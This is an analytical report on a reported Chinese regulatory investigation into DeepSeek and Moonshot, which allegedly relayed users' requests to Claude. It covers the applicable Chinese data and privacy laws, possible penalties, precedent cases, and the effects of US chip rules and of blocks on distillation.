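Anthropic does not allege, however, that Alibaba sent its customers' requests to Claude, so an official looking for leaked Chinese data would have found no lead in that part of the report, however large the numbers. The same is true of Zhipu. In the MiniMax and SenseTime cases, other people's data allegedly flowed towards China.

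Nothing in the reporting supports another possible explanation, that the CAC was reluctant to take on Alibaba, one of China's largest technology companies. Digital Policy Alert lists Alibaba in the July results of the CAC's campaign on AI applications, so the regulator does not seem to exempt the company from scrutiny. The CAC also reportedly summoned Alibaba along with the others this time, and may have been satisfied with its answers.

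Xiaomi is a harder test because Anthropic did accuse it over user data. Caixin named Xiaomi alongside DeepSeek and Moonshot on 12 September, so the accusation reached the mainland Chinese press within two days. If the CAC had been concerned with any misuse of users' conversations, it would have had good reason to keep investigating Xiaomi too.

Several differences could explain why it did not. Xiaomi's alleged traffic was small and months old, and its users had apparently not received Claude's answers. More importantly, none of Anthropic's examples of Chinese military, police or corporate secrets came from Xiaomi, and many of Xiaomi's affected users were probably abroad. A Chinese regulator would probably worry less about a foreign programmer's code than about cameras outside military sites in Chengdu.

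Dellinger's article quotes Anthropic's description of the Xiaomi material and wrongly implies that Moonshot and DeepSeek may have exposed it. 24 Канал takes the mistake further, saying that Chinese users had sent all this information to DeepSeek and Moonshot believing it would stay in China.

Yang's explanation therefore accounts for both omissions. It also suggests that the CAC cared more about state and industrial secrets than about users' privacy in general. That inference is based on the choice of companies, and it would fail if the CAC was still pursuing Xiaomi out of public view.

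Under this explanation, the CAC might have gone to different offices if Anthropic had picked different examples. The CAC's choice of DeepSeek and Moonshot therefore shows only that the published evidence against them was more alarming, not that they leaked more than the other five companies.

### How well supported the account is

Many outlets in several languages carried the news within two days, but this adds little to its reliability because they were repeating The Information, sometimes second-hand. Stan noted that The Next Web had not independently verified the story. 24 Канал relied on Gizmodo's summary of The Information's article and slightly changed the meaning. In Gizmodo, the American journalist Dellinger had judged the exposure of user data "arguably more relevant" to the regulator's work than distillation. 24 Канал turned this opinion into a statement that the regulator was more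 worried about sensitive information leaking abroad, which may well be true.

The investigation probably took place, but the details of how it proceeded are less certain. The original report is stronger for naming its two reporters, the regulator and both companies. It also describes visits to particular offices, which the companies could easily have denied if they had not happened. Neither company had commented publicly when Stan wrote, but their silence is weak evidence, since a Chinese company would be unlikely to want to discuss its regulator with the foreign press whether the story was true or false.

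The table sets out what each of the main points depends on. None of them has an official source.

| Point | Reported by | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| The CAC was investigating DeepSeek and Moonshot | The Information | unnamed people |
| The CAC first summoned all seven companies | Yang, in her post; 三村 | Yang's reporting, sources unnamed |
| Officials went to both offices and questioned executives and staff | Sputnik; 三村 | unnamed people, at second hand |
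| The government feared the exposure of military, police and corporate data | Sputnik | unnamed people, at second hand |
| The CAC had not decided on a penalty by 22 September | Stan; 三村 | The Information's report, at second hand |
| Anthropic's examples led the CAC to these two companies | Yang, in her post | her explanation, which fits the omission of Alibaba and Xiaomi |
| The investigation began between 10 and 22 September | no outlet | inference from the reported trigger |
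| State and industrial secrets mattered more to the CAC than privacy | no outlet | inference from the choice of companies |

The CAC is not known to have confirmed or denied any of this. As of 24 September, 三村 had found no CAC notice announcing an investigation, and no public document establishing that state secrets had leaked or that either company had broken Chinese law. The commerce ministry's statement of 9 September and Caixin's article both came too early to bear on the investigation. Sputnik's report is in Chinese, but it comes from a Russian state agency and credits Western technology media, so it is not confirmation from inside China.

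Without a notice, there is no way to tell which law the CAC was applying or whether it had opened a formal case. "Investigating" could mean either asking preliminary questions that officials might drop without any public record or gathering evidence for an order or a fine.

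## What Chinese law forbids and how earlier data cases ended

Few Chinese laws could apply to relaying, and which ones do depends mainly on what the request contained. A customer's telephone number, a power company's network plan and a classified military document fall under different laws, with different penalties and sometimes different authorities. One rule protects anything a user types into a chatbot, but it carries almost no penalty of its own.

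### Personal information

The Personal Information Protection Law, which took effect in November 2021, carries the heaviest fines. Under Article 4, it covers any recorded information related to an identified or identifiable person (China Justice Observer, *Personal Information Protection Law of China*, 2021). That includes the name at the foot of a pasted email and every row of an uploaded customer list.

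A company needs a legal ground for handling such information. The usual ground is consent, which must be voluntary, explicit and fully informed (Article 14). If the company changes its purpose or method, it must ask for consent again. Consent isn't required when the company needs the information to perform a contract with the person (Article 13). Someone who asks Kimi a question expects Moonshot to process it, so a chatbot's ordinary work raises little legal difficulty.

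The law sets stricter conditions for giving the information to another company. Under Article 23, the company sharing it must tell people who the recipient is, what it will receive and how it will use it. The company must also get their "separate consent", and accepting general terms of service does not count. Article 39 sets similar conditions for recipients abroad and also requires the company to explain how people can exercise their rights against the recipient. If Moonshot and DeepSeek relayed personal information without telling anyone, they probably broke both articles, and a clause about unnamed "outside service providers" would not have been enough to comply.

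The companies could argue that they needed no consent because they had to forward the request to answer it. This argument is weak because each company had its own model, which the customer had chosen. They could also describe Anthropic as a contractor working on their instructions, much like a hosting company. Article 21 allows this only under an agreement that sets the purpose, duration and method of the work, and it requires the company to supervise the contractor. Anthropic can hardly have made such an agreement with the companies, since it did not know they were its customers.

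Stricter rules cover sensitive information, which includes biometrics, medical and financial details, a person's whereabouts, and anything about a child under 14. A company may handle it only for a specific and necessary purpose, with strict protection and the person's separate consent (Articles 28 and 29).

Before sending any personal information abroad, a company must also assess the risks in writing and keep the assessment for at least three years (Articles 55 and 56). An official could ask for it on the first day of an investigation. If Moonshot or DeepSeek could not produce one, the CAC could establish a breach by finding personal information in a single relayed request.

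### Permission to send data abroad

A company needs more than a person's consent to send their information abroad. Article 38 normally also requires it to pass a security assessment run by the CAC, obtain a certificate from an approved institution, or sign the CAC's standard contract with the recipient. The CAC relaxed these requirements in March 2024 with its *Provisions on Promoting and Regulating Cross-border Data Flows* (translated by Hao, 2024). The requirements for an ordinary company now depend on how many people's information it has sent abroad since 1 January of the current year.

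| Data sent abroad | What the company needs |
|---|---|
| Personal information of up to 100,000 people, none of it sensitive | none of the three |
| Personal information of 100,000 to 1 million people, none of it sensitive | standard contract or certificate |
| Sensitive information of fewer than 10,000 people | standard contract or certificate |
| Personal information of 1 million people or more, or sensitive information of 10,000 or more | CAC security assessment |
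| Any important data | CAC security assessment |

A company in the top row must still inform people, get their consent and assess the risks (Article 10 of the 2024 rules). Moonshot could therefore have broken the law even if it relayed very little personal information.

Neither company is easy to place in the table, because the CAC counts people and Anthropic counted requests. The almost 300,000 requests that Moonshot allegedly relayed in ten days could have come from nearly 300,000 people, or from 10,000 people who each sent about 30. Many may have contained no personal information. But people described in a request count as well as the person who typed it. Even one file with the ID numbers and movements of 10,000 residents would require a security assessment. The engineers in Anthropic's report who were building a police system might well upload such a file, though Anthropic does not say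 that they did.

For larger transfers, Moonshot and DeepSeek had no realistic way to comply. The standard contract requires the recipient's signature, and Anthropic refuses to sell Claude to Chinese companies, so neither company could have signed under its own name and kept its access to Claude.

The CAC might also have put Xiaomi aside because of the 2024 rules. Article 4 exempts personal information that a company collects abroad, processes in China and sends out again, if the company adds no domestic personal information or important data. Many of the Xiaomi users in Anthropic's report appear to have been foreigners, so Xiaomi might not have needed the CAC's permission, though it would still have needed the users' consent.

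### Important data

The Data Security Law covers business and government data, even when it isn't about individuals. It gives special protection to "important data", meaning data whose leak could harm national security, the economy or the public interest. Article 21, in DigiChina's *Translation* (2021), directs regions and government departments to draw up catalogues of important data. Stricter rules apply to "core national data", which concerns matters such as national security and the lifelines of the economy.

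Under Article 31, the CAC and other departments make the rules for ordinary companies that export important data. The 2024 rules require a security assessment for exporting any amount. A customer's consent doesn't change this, because the law protects the state's interests, which the customer cannot waive.

Moonshot and DeepSeek have a good defence here. Under Article 2 of the 2024 rules, a company need not seek an assessment for important data unless the authorities have notified it that the data is important or announced this publicly. A chatbot company that receives thousands of lines of unfamiliar code would rarely know that a ministry had listed the system the code belongs to. However, the same article requires companies to identify and declare important data, and officials could object that a company that never looked has not done so. The rules do not settle whether notice given to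 a state enterprise also binds the company whose chatbot the enterprise's engineer uses.

Other duties in the law apply to all data. Companies must run a data security management system (Article 27). When an incident occurs, they must act at once, notify users and report to the authorities (Article 29). Article 36, which forbids giving data stored in China to foreign courts or law enforcement without approval, probably does not apply, because Anthropic is a private company and neither Moonshot nor DeepSeek is accused of sending anything to the American government.

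### Whatever a user types

The Interim Measures for generative AI, which the CAC and six other bodies issued in 2023, contain the rule that most closely fits relaying. Article 11, in AGORA's *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2023), requires providers to keep users' inputs confidential and forbids sharing them illegally. It protects source code and business plans as well as personal details. Article 22 extends the measures to services offered through programming interfaces, so DeepSeek could not avoid them by arguing that the affected customers used coding tools instead of its chat app.

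The word "illegally" weakens the rule, because officials may have to identify another law that the transfer broke. Article 21 also relies on the data laws for penalties. Where those laws set none, it allows only a warning, public criticism or an order to correct the fault. Officials can suspend the service if the company refuses to comply or the case is serious. An earlier draft included a fine of up to 100,000 yuan, but the final version omits it (Library of Congress, 2023).

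Article 7 of the measures requires providers to train on data and base models from lawful sources. The CAC could in principle use it against a company that trained on answers obtained through false accounts. But that would contradict the Ministry of Commerce, which has said publicly that the American complaints about distillation have no legal basis. A case about customers' data avoids this conflict.

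Relaying also undermines the official vetting of chatbots. Article 17 requires services that can influence public opinion to undergo a security assessment and register their algorithms. If a provider registers its own model but displays answers from Claude, the public is using a model that regulators have not vetted. The measures do not address this, but a regulator that closely controls what chatbots tell the public would be unlikely to overlook it.

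Amendments to the Cybersecurity Law that took effect on 1 January 2026 raised fines and added an article on AI, according to the Library of Congress' *China* (2026). In CSET's *Cybersecurity Law of the People's Republic of China* (2026), Article 42 requires network operators to keep user information strictly secret, and Article 44 forbids them to give personal information to others without consent. But Article 71 refers breaches of Article 44 to other laws for punishment, and the penalty chapter sets no fine for breaching Article 42.

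The law's own fines are for poor network protection (Article 61). They could apply if officials treated relaying as a failure to prevent leaks, although the article better fits a company that let an intruder in than one that deliberately sent the data out.

The Cybersecurity Law may matter more as a source of evidence. Article 23 requires operators to keep network logs for at least six months. Logs going back to about 10 March should therefore still have existed on 10 September, covering the whole period for which Anthropic gave totals for Moonshot and DeepSeek. These logs might show when and where traffic went without preserving what customers wrote.

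### State secrets

A document can be extremely sensitive without being a state secret. Article 2 of the State Secrets Law, as given in NPC Observer's *Law on Guarding State Secrets 2024 Revision Comparison Chart* (2024), defines a state secret as a matter that bears on national security and interests, that officials have designated through a legal procedure, and that is restricted to certain people for a certain time. WilmerHale's *China Revised the State Secrets Law* (2024) stresses that officials can designate matters on a broad range of subjects.

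The 2024 revision also introduced "work secrets", which are matters that arise in official work and are not state secrets but would still do some harm if leaked (The Atlas News, *China Passes Revised Keeping State Secrets Law*, 2024). A police force's internal software might qualify.

If relayed material contained state secrets, the CAC would no longer have sole authority over the case. Article 53 of the Data Security Law places such data under the secrecy law, and Article 54 leaves military data to rules made by the Central Military Commission, which commands the armed forces. Illegally supplying state secrets to a foreign organisation is a crime under Article 111 of the Criminal Law. The usual sentence is five to ten years in prison, with life imprisonment possible in the worst cases.

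Prosecutors would have difficulty applying that article to a system that automatically forwarded requests nobody at Moonshot or DeepSeek had read. Users would be at greater legal risk, because someone who typed classified material into a commercial chatbot had probably broken the secrecy rules before the request was forwarded to Claude.

### What a penalty could amount to

The table lists the administrative penalties most relevant to relaying. The fines under the Data Security Law come from the National People's Congress' *Data Security Law of the People's Republic of China* (2021).

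| Provision and breach | Ordinary case | Serious case | Responsible individuals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Personal Information Protection Law, Article 66: unlawful handling or transfer | correction order, warning, loss of illegal gains, suspension of the app's service; up to 1 million yuan if the company refuses to correct | up to 50 million yuan or 5% of the previous year's turnover; possible suspension of business or loss of licence | 10,000 to 100,000 yuan; in serious cases 100,000 to 1 million and a possible ban from management |
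| Data Security Law, Article 46: unlawful export of important data | rectification order and warning; possible fine of 100,000 to 1 million yuan | 1 million to 10 million yuan; possible suspension or loss of licence | 10,000 to 100,000 yuan; in serious cases 100,000 to 1 million |
| Data Security Law, Article 45: poor data protection or failure to report an incident | rectification order and warning; possible fine of 50,000 to 500,000 yuan | 500,000 to 2 million yuan; 2 million to 10 million if core data is involved | 10,000 to 100,000 yuan; in serious cases 50,000 to 200,000 |
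| Cybersecurity Law, Article 61: poor network protection | rectification order and warning; possible fine of 10,000 to 50,000 yuan, rising to 500,000 if harm follows | 500,000 to 2 million yuan; up to 10 million in exceptional cases | 10,000 to 100,000 yuan; up to 1 million in exceptional cases |
| Interim Measures, Article 21: unlawful disclosure of user inputs | penalties in the laws above, otherwise a warning, criticism or correction order | suspension of the service | none of their own |

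The most important word in the table is "serious", which Article 66 does not define. In an ordinary case involving personal information, a company that corrects the fault when ordered pays no fine, though it may lose illegal gains. If the case is serious, a fine is compulsory and can reach 5% of turnover. Much of the CAC's decision therefore depends on whether it classifies the breach as serious. It could reasonably consider the number of people affected, the sensitivity of their data and any attempt at concealment.

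Under the turnover limit, a hypothetical company with a turnover of 3 billion yuan in the previous year could be fined up to 5% of that, or 150 million yuan (about $22 million at the exchange rate CSET uses). This is three times the fixed limit of 50 million yuan. The two limits are equal at a turnover of 1 billion yuan, and below that the fixed limit is higher. Article 66 does not specify which limit the regulator must use, so in practice the higher one probably sets the ceiling. The actual fine may be much smaller. If the CAC chose 1%, the company would pay 30 million yuan.

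Delay could be expensive for a fast-growing company. Suppose the invented company doubled its turnover to 6 billion yuan the following year. If the CAC bases the maximum fine on turnover in the year before its decision, waiting from December to January would raise that maximum from 150 million to 300 million yuan.

Article 29 of China's Administrative Penalties Law forbids more than one fine for the same act, so the CAC could not add up the fines in the table for a single act. Where several laws apply, the article prescribes the highest fine. For a relayed request that contained both personal information and important data, the CAC would therefore probably apply the Personal Information Protection Law.

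A company that illegally exported a list of customers' telephone numbers would therefore face a much higher maximum fine than one that illegally exported a state enterprise's source code, even though a foreign intelligence service might value the code far more. The CAC can make up for the lower fine by suspending a service. For a company the size of DeepSeek or Moonshot, even a month without new customers could hurt more than the largest fine under the Data Security Law.

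Companies can also receive a lighter penalty. Article 73 of the amended Cybersecurity Law refers to the leniency rules in the Administrative Penalties Law. China Daily's *High penalties suggested for data breaches* (2025) describes grounds proposed in a draft of the amendment, including voluntarily undoing the harm, promptly correcting a minor breach, and proving that the company was not at fault. Stopping the relaying would help either company, but it could not retrieve what Anthropic had already received. A company would find it very hard to argue that it was not at fault if an engineer had written software to pick out certain users' requests and send them to Claude.

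The CAC's one available measure against Anthropic itself is Article 42 of the Personal Information Protection Law. If a foreign organisation's handling of personal information harms Chinese citizens' rights or national security, the CAC can put the organisation on a public list and restrict or forbid transfers of personal information to it. Anthropic could answer that it never sought the data and tries to keep Chinese companies out. A listing would support Anthropic's own ban, so it might be an attractive gesture for Beijing and do Anthropic little harm.

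Customers may also be able to sue, though they would first have to learn that their requests were among those relayed. In a claim over personal information, the company has to prove that it was not at fault (Article 69), and prosecutors or approved organisations can bring a case if many people are affected (Article 70).

### The engineer's request, question by question

The engineer who used Kimi to build a state-owned enterprise's internal system exposed code and live credentials. In a hypothetical case, officials find one of the engineer's requests in Moonshot's records, along with Claude's answer.

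Officials would probably begin with personal information. Code often contains none, but programmers leave names in comments and test software on real staff records, and a login might include an employee's name. The engineer's identity may not have left China, because Moonshot allegedly sent the requests through accounts that were not in the customer's name. If officials found only a few names, they would have evidence of a breach of the consent rules but a poor basis for a large fine.

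Whether the code was important data would depend on what the system does. Software that controls a power grid is much more likely to qualify than software for booking meeting rooms. Officials would check the relevant catalogue and ask whether anyone had notified Moonshot. Credentials are harder to classify because a password may not appear in any catalogue, yet it could open a database full of important data. Chinese rules on cross-border transfer also cover letting a foreign recipient access data stored in China, but a password in Anthropic's logs does not show that Anthropic used it or that Moonshot meant to grant access.

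Officials would also ask the enterprise whether it had designated any of the material as secret. If it had, they would have to involve the secrecy authorities. If it had not, they could not classify the material as a state secret afterwards merely because the leak was embarrassing.

Moonshot looks like the exporter, because the engineer sent the request to Moonshot, a Beijing company, and Moonshot decided to send it on. This would hold even if the request went only to a server in Hong Kong, since Chinese data law generally treats Hong Kong as outside the mainland's borders, according to the notes to CSET's translation.

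The enterprise might also have to answer questions. If it operates critical information infrastructure, such as a power or telecommunications network, Article 38 of the Cybersecurity Law requires it to sign a secrecy agreement with its network service suppliers. Moonshot might have broken that agreement if the enterprise bought Kimi formally. If the engineer instead opened an account on their own, the enterprise would need to explain how its passwords ended up in a public chatbot.

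Consent would resolve little of the legal problem, because the engineer could agree to the transfer of only their own personal details, not their colleagues' details or the enterprise's code. Moonshot would also need to show that it had named Anthropic and asked for consent separately, which would have meant telling customers that Kimi's answers came from Claude.

The published facts of the engineer's case support finding a breach of the rule on user inputs, probably some breach of the consent rules, and possibly an illegal export of important data. This request alone would probably lead to a rectification order and at most a modest fine. The case would become serious only with many such requests or a finding that the system was in a catalogue. The Chengdu surveillance data is more dangerous for Moonshot because footage that identifies a person and shows their movements could be sensitive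 personal information, and some of the cameras stood outside military sites.

### How earlier cases ended

Chinese regulators have closed data cases with anything from a public notice to a fine of 8 billion yuan. The durations below run from the first public sign of each case to the announcement of its result, so the investigations may have taken longer.

| Case | Period | Duration | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
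| Didi, ride-hailing | July 2021 to July 2022 | 384 days | fine of 8.026 billion yuan; two executives fined 1 million each |
| CNKI, academic database | June 2022 to September 2023 | 439 days | fine of 50 million yuan and an order to stop illegal handling |
| Dior's Shanghai company | May to September 2025 | about four months | administrative penalty, amount not published |
| Campaign on AI applications, first phase | April to July 2026 | 67 days | removal of products, posts and accounts |

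Didi is the obvious comparison for a severe outcome. On 2 July 2021, two days after the company listed its shares in New York, the CAC announced a cybersecurity review and stopped it from registering new users. App stores then removed its app on the CAC's orders. A year later the CAC said it had found 16 violations in Didi's handling of personal information, as well as activities, which it did not describe, that seriously affected national security. It fined Didi between 4 and 5% of the company's 2021 revenue, close to the legal limit. Didi could not register new users again until January 2023, six months after the fine.

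Sputnik says the government in the relaying case fears that sensitive Chinese data might reach the United States, and many observers suspected the same fear behind the Didi review. But Didi held travel and identity records on hundreds of millions of people, and the CAC based its published findings on years of excessive collection inside China. The CAC also made that review public within days and restricted the company immediately. It has announced nothing comparable about DeepSeek or Moonshot, which suggests that it regarded the danger as less urgent or wanted to avoid attention.

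The CNKI case is closer in the kind of information at stake. When the CAC announced its review in June 2022, it cited the database's holdings on defence, major projects and key technologies, and important data from several industries. In September 2023 it fined CNKI 50 million yuan because 14 of the company's apps had mishandled personal information, for example by collecting it without consent or keeping it after users closed their accounts. The published violations included no leak of defence research.

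The DeepSeek and Moonshot cases could follow the same pattern. The CAC may be worried about military and industrial data but find consent violations easier to prove and less embarrassing to discuss, so a published penalty for privacy violations would not mean that officials had found no secrets. The conduct differs, however, because the published CNKI case concerned collecting too much data from users, while relaying concerns what a company did with requests that users had sent it willingly.

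The Dior case is the closest legal match. In May 2025, Dior told Chinese customers that an outsider had accessed their data. That September, the cybersecurity police announced that Dior's Shanghai company had sent customers' personal information to headquarters in France without a security assessment, standard contract or certificate. They also found that the company had not fully explained how headquarters would use the information, obtained separate consent, or encrypted or de-identified the data. Except for the finding on encryption and de-identification, a decision against Moonshot or DeepSeek could use almost the same wording.

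The Dior case was milder, though. Dior's Shanghai company sent shoppers' details to its own parent, which could easily have signed the standard contract. Nobody suggested that military or police data was involved, and customers knew they were dealing with Dior. The police, not the CAC, handled the case. It shows that Chinese authorities do punish undisclosed transfers abroad, and can do so within months, but it is little help in predicting a fine because no amount was published.

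The 2026 campaign on AI applications is the least useful of the four for predicting a penalty, even though it involved DeepSeek and the same regulator. It was part of an annual series of internet clean-ups, and its targets included fraud, deepfakes, disinformation and privacy violations, according to The Next Web's *China launches months-long campaign against AI misuse targeting deepfakes, fraud, and disinformation* (2026). The CAC's notice in GMT8 Press' *The Cyberspace Administration of China deploys the special action* sets out a four-month plan in two stages.

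According to the July results in MLex's *China removes 14,000 illegal AI products in nationwide cleanup* (2026), the authorities removed 14,000 illegal AI products, deleted over 6 million posts and closed more than 26,000 accounts. The OECD's *China Cracks Down on Harmful AI-Generated Content* (2026) adds 5.6 million posts, 49,000 accounts and 2,400 apps, in figures published on 1 September that probably describe the second stage.

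According to MLex's summary of the official statement, DeepSeek and several other large developers had made improvements while local authorities stepped up their checks. That reads as credit for cooperating. Digital Policy Alert names DeepSeek in a headline about enforcement, but neither source mentions a penalty against it, so the campaign gives no reason to treat DeepSeek as a repeat offender.

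In May 2025 a national cybersecurity centre named Moonshot's Kimi among 35 apps that had illegally collected personal data, according to OECD's *35 AI Chat Apps, Including Zhipu Qingyan and Kimi* (2025). Testers found the violations between 16 April and 15 May, and the notice was public by 20 May. Some of the apps had collected more data than users had authorised, and others had collected data unrelated to their service. The notice concerned data collection, not transfers abroad, but it would make it harder for Moonshot to claim a clean record.

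These precedents make a long silence unsurprising. If the relaying investigation began on 10 September 2026, the earliest plausible date, it had lasted 86 days by 5 December. With that start date, a case as long as Dior's would end in January 2027, and one as long as Didi's in late September 2027. Article 60 of the Administrative Penalties Law requires a penalty decision within 90 days of the authority formally opening a case, but the CAC may not have formally opened one, and other rules can allow longer.

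## What has followed: findings, company statements, products and users

As of 5 December 2026, there were no known press reports of a finding, penalty or rectification order in the investigation. There were also no known reports of a suspended service, a notice to affected users or a ban on using either company's products because of it. The last known reports about the case date from 24 September, when it was still open. Since then, the CAC may have dropped it, continued it or ordered changes without telling the public.

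A severe penalty would have been hard to hide. Users around the world would have noticed a suspension of Kimi or DeepSeek, and foreign reporters were writing about both companies in November. The Information, which broke the story of the investigation, opened its article *Chinese AI Firms Confront Dire Future* by blaming Chinese developers' troubles on the US government and American competitors. A Chinese order closing either service would surely have belonged in that opening. A warning or a private rectification order could have gone unnoticed, because only the CAC and the company would need to know about it.

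Reuters asked the CAC for comment in November and got no reply. The request was for a long article on distillation, which AsiaOne published as *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026), so the CAC's silence may have nothing to do with DeepSeek or Moonshot.

The same article gives no reason to expect a remedy aimed at distillation. At meetings in Chengdu in July, US Commerce Department officials complained to Chinese regulators about developers who collect American models' output. According to a US official, the Chinese side defended distillation as a standard technique and said it was open to acting where it amounted to intellectual property theft, but made no concrete commitments. Reuters also reviewed more than 300 Chinese papers, patents, company disclosures, job advertisements and government documents, and found that Beijing encourages distillation to make AI cheaper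 for manufacturers. The government documents contain no instruction to distil American models in particular.

An order against relaying could leave most of this activity unaffected, because distillation does not require customers' data. In a November 2024 paper that Reuters reviewed, researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1 model and translated them with another OpenAI model. They used the resulting 10,750 bilingual examples to train one of Alibaba's Qwen models further. A ban on relaying would not affect a project like that, but it would deprive Moonshot and DeepSeek of real customers' requests as training material. Those requests are useful because they show what people ask for, but the companies could still write their own questions.

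### What the companies have said

Neither company answered Bloomberg's questions about Anthropic's report. Those questions concerned relaying and came before the investigation was publicly known, since 林 dates a republished version of Bloomberg's article to 11 September. Neither company had commented publicly on the investigation when Stan wrote about it on 22 September, and no later statement from either has surfaced.

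Moonshot's staff were less reserved in July, when Randy Xian mocked the White House's accusation about K3. An employee who joked about relaying in late September would have done so while the CAC was questioning colleagues. Legal caution is at least as good an explanation for the change as guilt.

In early September the Chinese outlet LatePost reported that Moonshot had applied confidentially to list its shares in Hong Kong, according to The Information's *Moonshot AI Files Confidentially for Hong Kong IPO*. Because of new demands from Chinese regulators, Moonshot had to dismantle a corporate structure built around an overseas holding company before it could apply. By 10 September it was also considering a listing in Shanghai, according to *Chinese AI startup Moonshot reportedly eyes Hong Kong, Shanghai dual-listing* (Ruberry, 2026), which attributes this to the company's need for cash and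 a long queue of applicants in Hong Kong. Moonshot therefore had these plans before the CAC could have reacted to Anthropic's report.

The investigation could still delay the listing. China's 2023 rules on overseas listings, which cover Hong Kong, bar a company from listing while the authorities are formally investigating it for a major breach of the law. Whether this applies to Moonshot depends on whether the CAC has formally opened a case and how serious it considers the matter. A prospectus would normally have to describe any investigation material to investors, but a confidential application keeps the draft private until late in the process.

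### Kimi and DeepSeek since September

DeepSeek was still serving customers in December. According to DeepSeek, Huawei's Ascend 950 chips already handled substantial live traffic for its V4.1 Flash model, TechNode reported that month in *DeepSeek opens production inference code for Huawei Ascend chips*. That makes a general suspension very unlikely, but it does not show whether DeepSeek has stopped relaying requests. Anthropic accused it of forwarding only selected requests that came through coding tools, so DeepSeek's own models could have been answering most customers all along.

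Moonshot's release schedule also gives no indication of whether the CAC investigation has affected the company. Moonshot usually leaves six months between major models, according to The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026). K3 came out in mid-July, so its successor would not be due until about mid-January 2027, and an autumn without a new flagship model would be normal even without an investigation.

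Customers would barely notice the most likely change. If officials told Moonshot to stop relaying requests to Claude, Kimi would have to answer the about 30,000 a day that Moonshot had allegedly been sending there. Some customers might notice different answers, but the app, its name and its price could stay the same.

DeepSeek has made a similar change before. In April 2025, South Korea's Personal Information Protection Commission announced that DeepSeek had sent users' prompts without their consent to Volcano Engine, a cloud company affiliated with ByteDance. DeepSeek had stopped doing so two weeks earlier. Its app returned to South Korean app stores a few days after the announcement, having been unavailable there since February. The South Korean regulator published its findings, but if the CAC does not, customers may never learn that anything changed.

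Several events that look like consequences of the investigation have other explanations or concern other companies. Kimi stopped accepting new paying consumers on 19 July, almost two months before Anthropic's report. 李 (2026), in *Anthropic的中国门徒*, writes that requests from developers worldwide had brought Moonshot's servers close to their limit within 48 hours of K3's release. The company said demand had far exceeded its expectations and left it short of computing power.

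That shortage probably explains little of the relaying. A company without enough chips could free some by having Claude answer requests, but 30,000 requests a day would free few chips for a service with so many users, and Anthropic did not say which ten days its count of relayed requests covered. Anthropic's allegation that Moonshot saved relayed exchanges for training suggests a stronger motive.

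In late November, Apple removed MiniMax from its App Store, according to a headline in The News International's *US chip curbs and distillation crackdown slow Chinese AI model rollouts* (2026). MiniMax was not one of the two companies the CAC later investigated, so the removal is not evidence of a measure against Kimi or DeepSeek.

New limits on the two companies' models could also have a cause other than the investigation. Beijing was already considering tighter control over Chinese AI technology in early July, according to TechNews' *中國醞釀對 DeepSeek 和月之暗面 AI 模型收緊管控* (2026), which summarises a Wall Street Journal report. The contest over AI was intensifying, and DeepSeek's and Moonshot's cheap models had become popular with American companies. The July plans concern who may use Chinese technology, so a rule limiting foreign access to Kimi, for instance, would fit them much better than the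 CAC's September investigation into where Chinese users' data went.

### Audits at other companies

The audits that Rahmoune mentioned on 23 September are the only reported effect on the rest of the industry. Nobody has since published the names of the audited companies or the results. Given the date, the audits are likely connected to the investigation, though Anthropic's report alone could have prompted them.

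An audit limited to relaying would miss data that employees send abroad themselves. An engineer who pastes an employer's code into one of the transfer stations that resell access to Claude sends that code abroad, even if the employer's own chatbot has never relayed anything. If the service sells its logs, the code may also end up for sale in China. A thorough audit would therefore have to cover employees' use of Claude as well as the company's handling of customers' requests on its servers.

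An audit could also lead a company to stop relaying without an order from the CAC. A company that found the practice in its systems in September would have had good reason to end it before officials asked, and little reason to announce that it had stopped.

### The American chip rule and the blocks on distillation

In November the press reported delays and cancelled plans at several Chinese AI companies and traced them to American measures.

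One of these measures is a US Commerce Department rule that took effect on 19 November. American export controls stop Chinese developers from freely importing Nvidia's most advanced chips, so many had rented them in data centres outside China. The new rule requires a licence when Chinese companies use large amounts of this rented computing power. According to The News International, the threshold is roughly equivalent to 750 Nvidia H100 chips, which is low for companies that train models with trillions of parameters.

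The News International reports that Moonshot recently cancelled a $150 million deal to use Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips in an Indonesian data centre. People familiar with the matter told The Business Times that Moonshot expected to need a year or more between major releases, instead of six months, if it lost all its overseas computing power. That could delay K3's successor from January 2027 to July or later.

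The chip rule is enough to explain why Moonshot gave up the deal. The CAC's investigation could conceivably have contributed, though nobody has reported it as a reason. Indonesia also counts as abroad under Chinese data law, so training a model there on stored conversations with Chinese users would raise many of the same questions as relaying. A company under investigation for sending data abroad might prefer to avoid that.

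Anthropic and OpenAI have also added pressure by getting better at detecting and blocking distillation. Zhipu had planned to release its next flagship model, GLM-5.5, in November. It missed that date partly because of these safeguards, one person told The Business Times, and the chip rule could push the release into the first quarter of 2027 or later.

Zhipu is a useful comparison because the CAC reportedly summoned it in September but then concentrated on DeepSeek and Moonshot. The delay to Zhipu's flagship model suggests that American measures can hold up a release even without a Chinese investigation. Zhipu released a smaller model, GLM-5.4, on 23 November, so the summons had not stopped it from launching products.

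DeepSeek's researchers estimated in October that they were roughly three to six months behind the best American models, and that the gap could grow to nine months if they lost all access to distillation, according to The News International. The title of Ahmed (2026), *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, also gives the nine-month figure, but without that condition.

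The condition implies that DeepSeek still had some access to lose in October, after the CAC had begun its investigation. If the estimate is genuine, the CAC had probably not stopped DeepSeek's distillation by then. However, DeepSeek may have stopped forwarding customers' requests and continued distilling with its own prompts.

People disagree about how much Chinese developers would lose without distillation. A US official told Reuters that Washington considers it the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap with American ones. Two people familiar with Chinese developers' work called it one factor alongside better engineering, algorithms, data and model design. The DeepSeek estimate fits the second view somewhat better, because an extra three to six months would be a serious setback for DeepSeek but would not stop it from competing.

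The American blocks also make it harder to tell whether the CAC has changed anything. Relaying and distillation both depend on working Claude accounts, so every fraudulent account that Anthropic closes makes both more difficult. If Anthropic reported next year that Moonshot's relayed requests had stopped, it could not easily tell whether Moonshot had obeyed a Chinese order or run out of accounts.

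### What users can know and do

A Kimi customer who read about the accusation in Caixin could not tell from the article whether their own requests had gone to Claude. Moonshot and DeepSeek are in the best position to tell users, but they could argue that deliberately forwarding a request to get an answer was not the kind of "incident" the Data Security Law requires them to report to users. A notice would also amount to a public admission while the CAC was still deciding what to do.

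Any restrictions on Kimi or DeepSeek inside Chinese state enterprises and police forces might well stay internal. If a state enterprise publicly banned Kimi, it would face questions about what its engineers had already typed into the chatbot.

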